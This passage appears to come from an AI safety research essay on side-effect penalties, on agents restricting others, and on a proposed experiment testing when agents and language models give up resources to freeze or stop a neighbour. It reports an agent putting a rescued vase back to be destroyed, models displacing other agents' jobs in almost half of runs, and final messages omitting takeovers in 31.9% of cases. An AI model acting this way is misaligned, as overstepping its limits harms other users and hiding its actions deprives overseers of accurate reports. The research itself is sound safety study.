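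where β sets the size of the penalty. One way to measure the difference is relative reachability, the average amount by which each state has become harder to reach than it was from the baseline.

Suppose the restaurant has 20 possible states, all reachable at the start, and the dish is uneaten in ten of them. Once the human eats, those ten are no longer reachable, so the difference from the starting state is 10/20, or 0.5. If the agent moves the dish off the belt instead, perhaps 18 states remain reachable, and the difference is 0.1. With β = 10, the penalty is 5 for letting the human eat and 1 for taking the dish away. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching its goal either way, so it takes the dish. In the experiment, an agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

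Penalizing an agent for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing removes this incentive, but can create another. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. Under some penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. For the same reason, an agent that freed a trapped neighbour might trap it again.

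Their solution is to ask at each step what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step only. The agent then incurs the penalty for moving the vase once, and has no reason to undo its work. This works only if doing nothing is a sensible default. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so almost any other damage would look acceptable by comparison.

In a noisy world, the two branches of the comparison must also contain the same random events. Otherwise, a gust of wind that occurs in only one branch looks like something the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem by using a perfect model of simple worlds.

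Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open carries a similar risk. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a two-state example in which, for most sets of possible future tasks, the agent does better by holding the world in its first state than by following the default. Designers also need to test any reward for others' options for this problem, because people often give up options deliberately, as when they eat a meal or enter a dead end to fetch something.

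### A direct test

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls for formal work on when disempowering others becomes useful for a wide range of goals. No published experiment appears to have varied world noise and neighbour noise separately while measuring how much agents give up to restrict each other. The following design would do this.

An agent starts each round at a fork in a small grid, with 10 units of food in store. It moves left or right, and both sides are equally good, so going the wrong way costs no food. A neighbour follows a fixed script that ignores the weather. The world and the neighbour each have two versions:

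| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| World | Moves work as intended, and the weather leaves the store alone | Wind reverses each move with probability 0.2, and the weather adds or removes 4 units with equal probability |
| Neighbour | Reverses the agent's move every fifth round, and leaves the store alone | Reverses each move with probability 0.2, and adds or removes 4 units with equal probability |

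The agent sees the round number, so it can allow for scheduled reversals. If the wind and the neighbour both reverse a move, the two reversals cancel out. The wind level is realistic for such experiments, since *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses grids where the agent slips sideways 10% or 20% of the time. Food gains and losses balance out, so all four combinations supply the same amount on average.

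The agent can spend 1 unit of food to freeze its neighbour for one round. If freezing never gained the agent any food, every copy would soon stop doing it, and any difference between copies would disappear. Each round therefore includes a berry worth between 0 and 2 units. The agent sees the berry's value but gets the berry only if it freezes the neighbour. An agent that only maximizes average food should freeze for berries worth more than 1 unit. A copy that freezes for smaller berries gives up food to restrict its neighbour, and the smallest berry for which it does so measures its inclination to restrict.

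The experimenters would train four kinds of agent in each combination. The first earns only the food. The second also earns half a unit for each bit of empowerment over its own position. The third loses half a unit for each bit of unpredictability in what it observes of the world and the neighbour. The fourth earns the logarithm of the food it has at the end of the round. The table gives the smallest berry for which each agent should freeze, so a lower number means a stronger inclination to freeze.

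| Agent's reward | Steady world, steady neighbour | Steady world, erratic neighbour | Erratic world, steady neighbour | Erratic world, erratic neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food plus empowerment | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Food minus surprise | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Logarithm of food | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 (always freezes) |

World noise weakens an agent's motive to constrain an erratic neighbour under empowerment, leaves it unchanged under surprise minimisation, and strengthens it under logarithmic utility. None of these accounts predicts that world noise has any effect when the neighbour is steady. The clearest evidence for the original claim would therefore come from agents that earn only food and train in the erratic world with a steady neighbour, if they still freeze the neighbour for smaller berries than agents from the steady world do.

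After training, the experimenters would turn off learning and test every copy in the steady world with the steady neighbour. A copy without memory can't tell that the wind has stopped, so it should act on the threshold it learned. A copy with memory might notice and adjust, particularly if its training switched between calm and noisy periods. A threshold that stayed below 1 after many calm rounds would be evidence of a lasting inclination.

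Noise can also make agents learn worse, and a poorly trained copy may freeze its neighbour by accident. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scales scores separately at each noise level to account for uneven difficulty. Here, the experimenters could add a decoy action that uses up 1 unit and does nothing. A copy that uses the decoy as often as the freeze is freezing by mistake. If some copies still get less food, the experimenters should make up the difference with a fixed bonus per round, because making berries more valuable would change the gain from freezing.

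A second version would let the agent move out of the neighbour's reach for the same 1 unit. This would show whether it prefers restraining the neighbour or moving away when both bring the same relief and the berry is absent. A third version would add a windless shelter with room for one agent. The refuge calculation predicts more exclusion in this version as the wind rises, so no increase would suggest that the agents hadn't learned the task.

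### A version for language models

Researchers could adapt NoisyAgent to run a similar test on language models. They would train copies of one model on a shared computer where another agent's jobs sometimes occupy a resource a copy needs. The jobs would run at either posted or random times, for the same total number of hours. Separately, tools would either work reliably or fail at random for reasons unrelated to the other agent. The copy could wait, find another way or stop the other agent's job, but stopping it would use up several of the copy's permitted tool calls. The researchers would adjust the time limits so that all four groups completed about the same share of tasks.

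The original model and all the copies would then take the ClashBench tests with no added faults. To measure the effect of environmental noise, the researchers would compare copies trained with reliable tools to copies trained with failing tools, using only those for which the other agent's jobs had run at posted times. Models already displace existing tasks in almost half of runs, so the rate has room to rise or fall. With one run of each of the 268 cases, two copies would need to differ by about nine percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Xie and colleagues' instruction to protect existing work changed the rate by only about six points, so the researchers should run each case several times.

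Such environments would also need to separate restriction from ordinary competition. *Fig* (2026), a system for drawing out particular behaviours in groups of agents, includes a scoring guide for sabotage that records attempts, completed actions and actual harm separately. Under this guide, neither a changed score nor an agent's own account counts as sufficient evidence. Agents' accounts can be incomplete. In 31.9% of the deliberate and successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the model's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the model had done about it.
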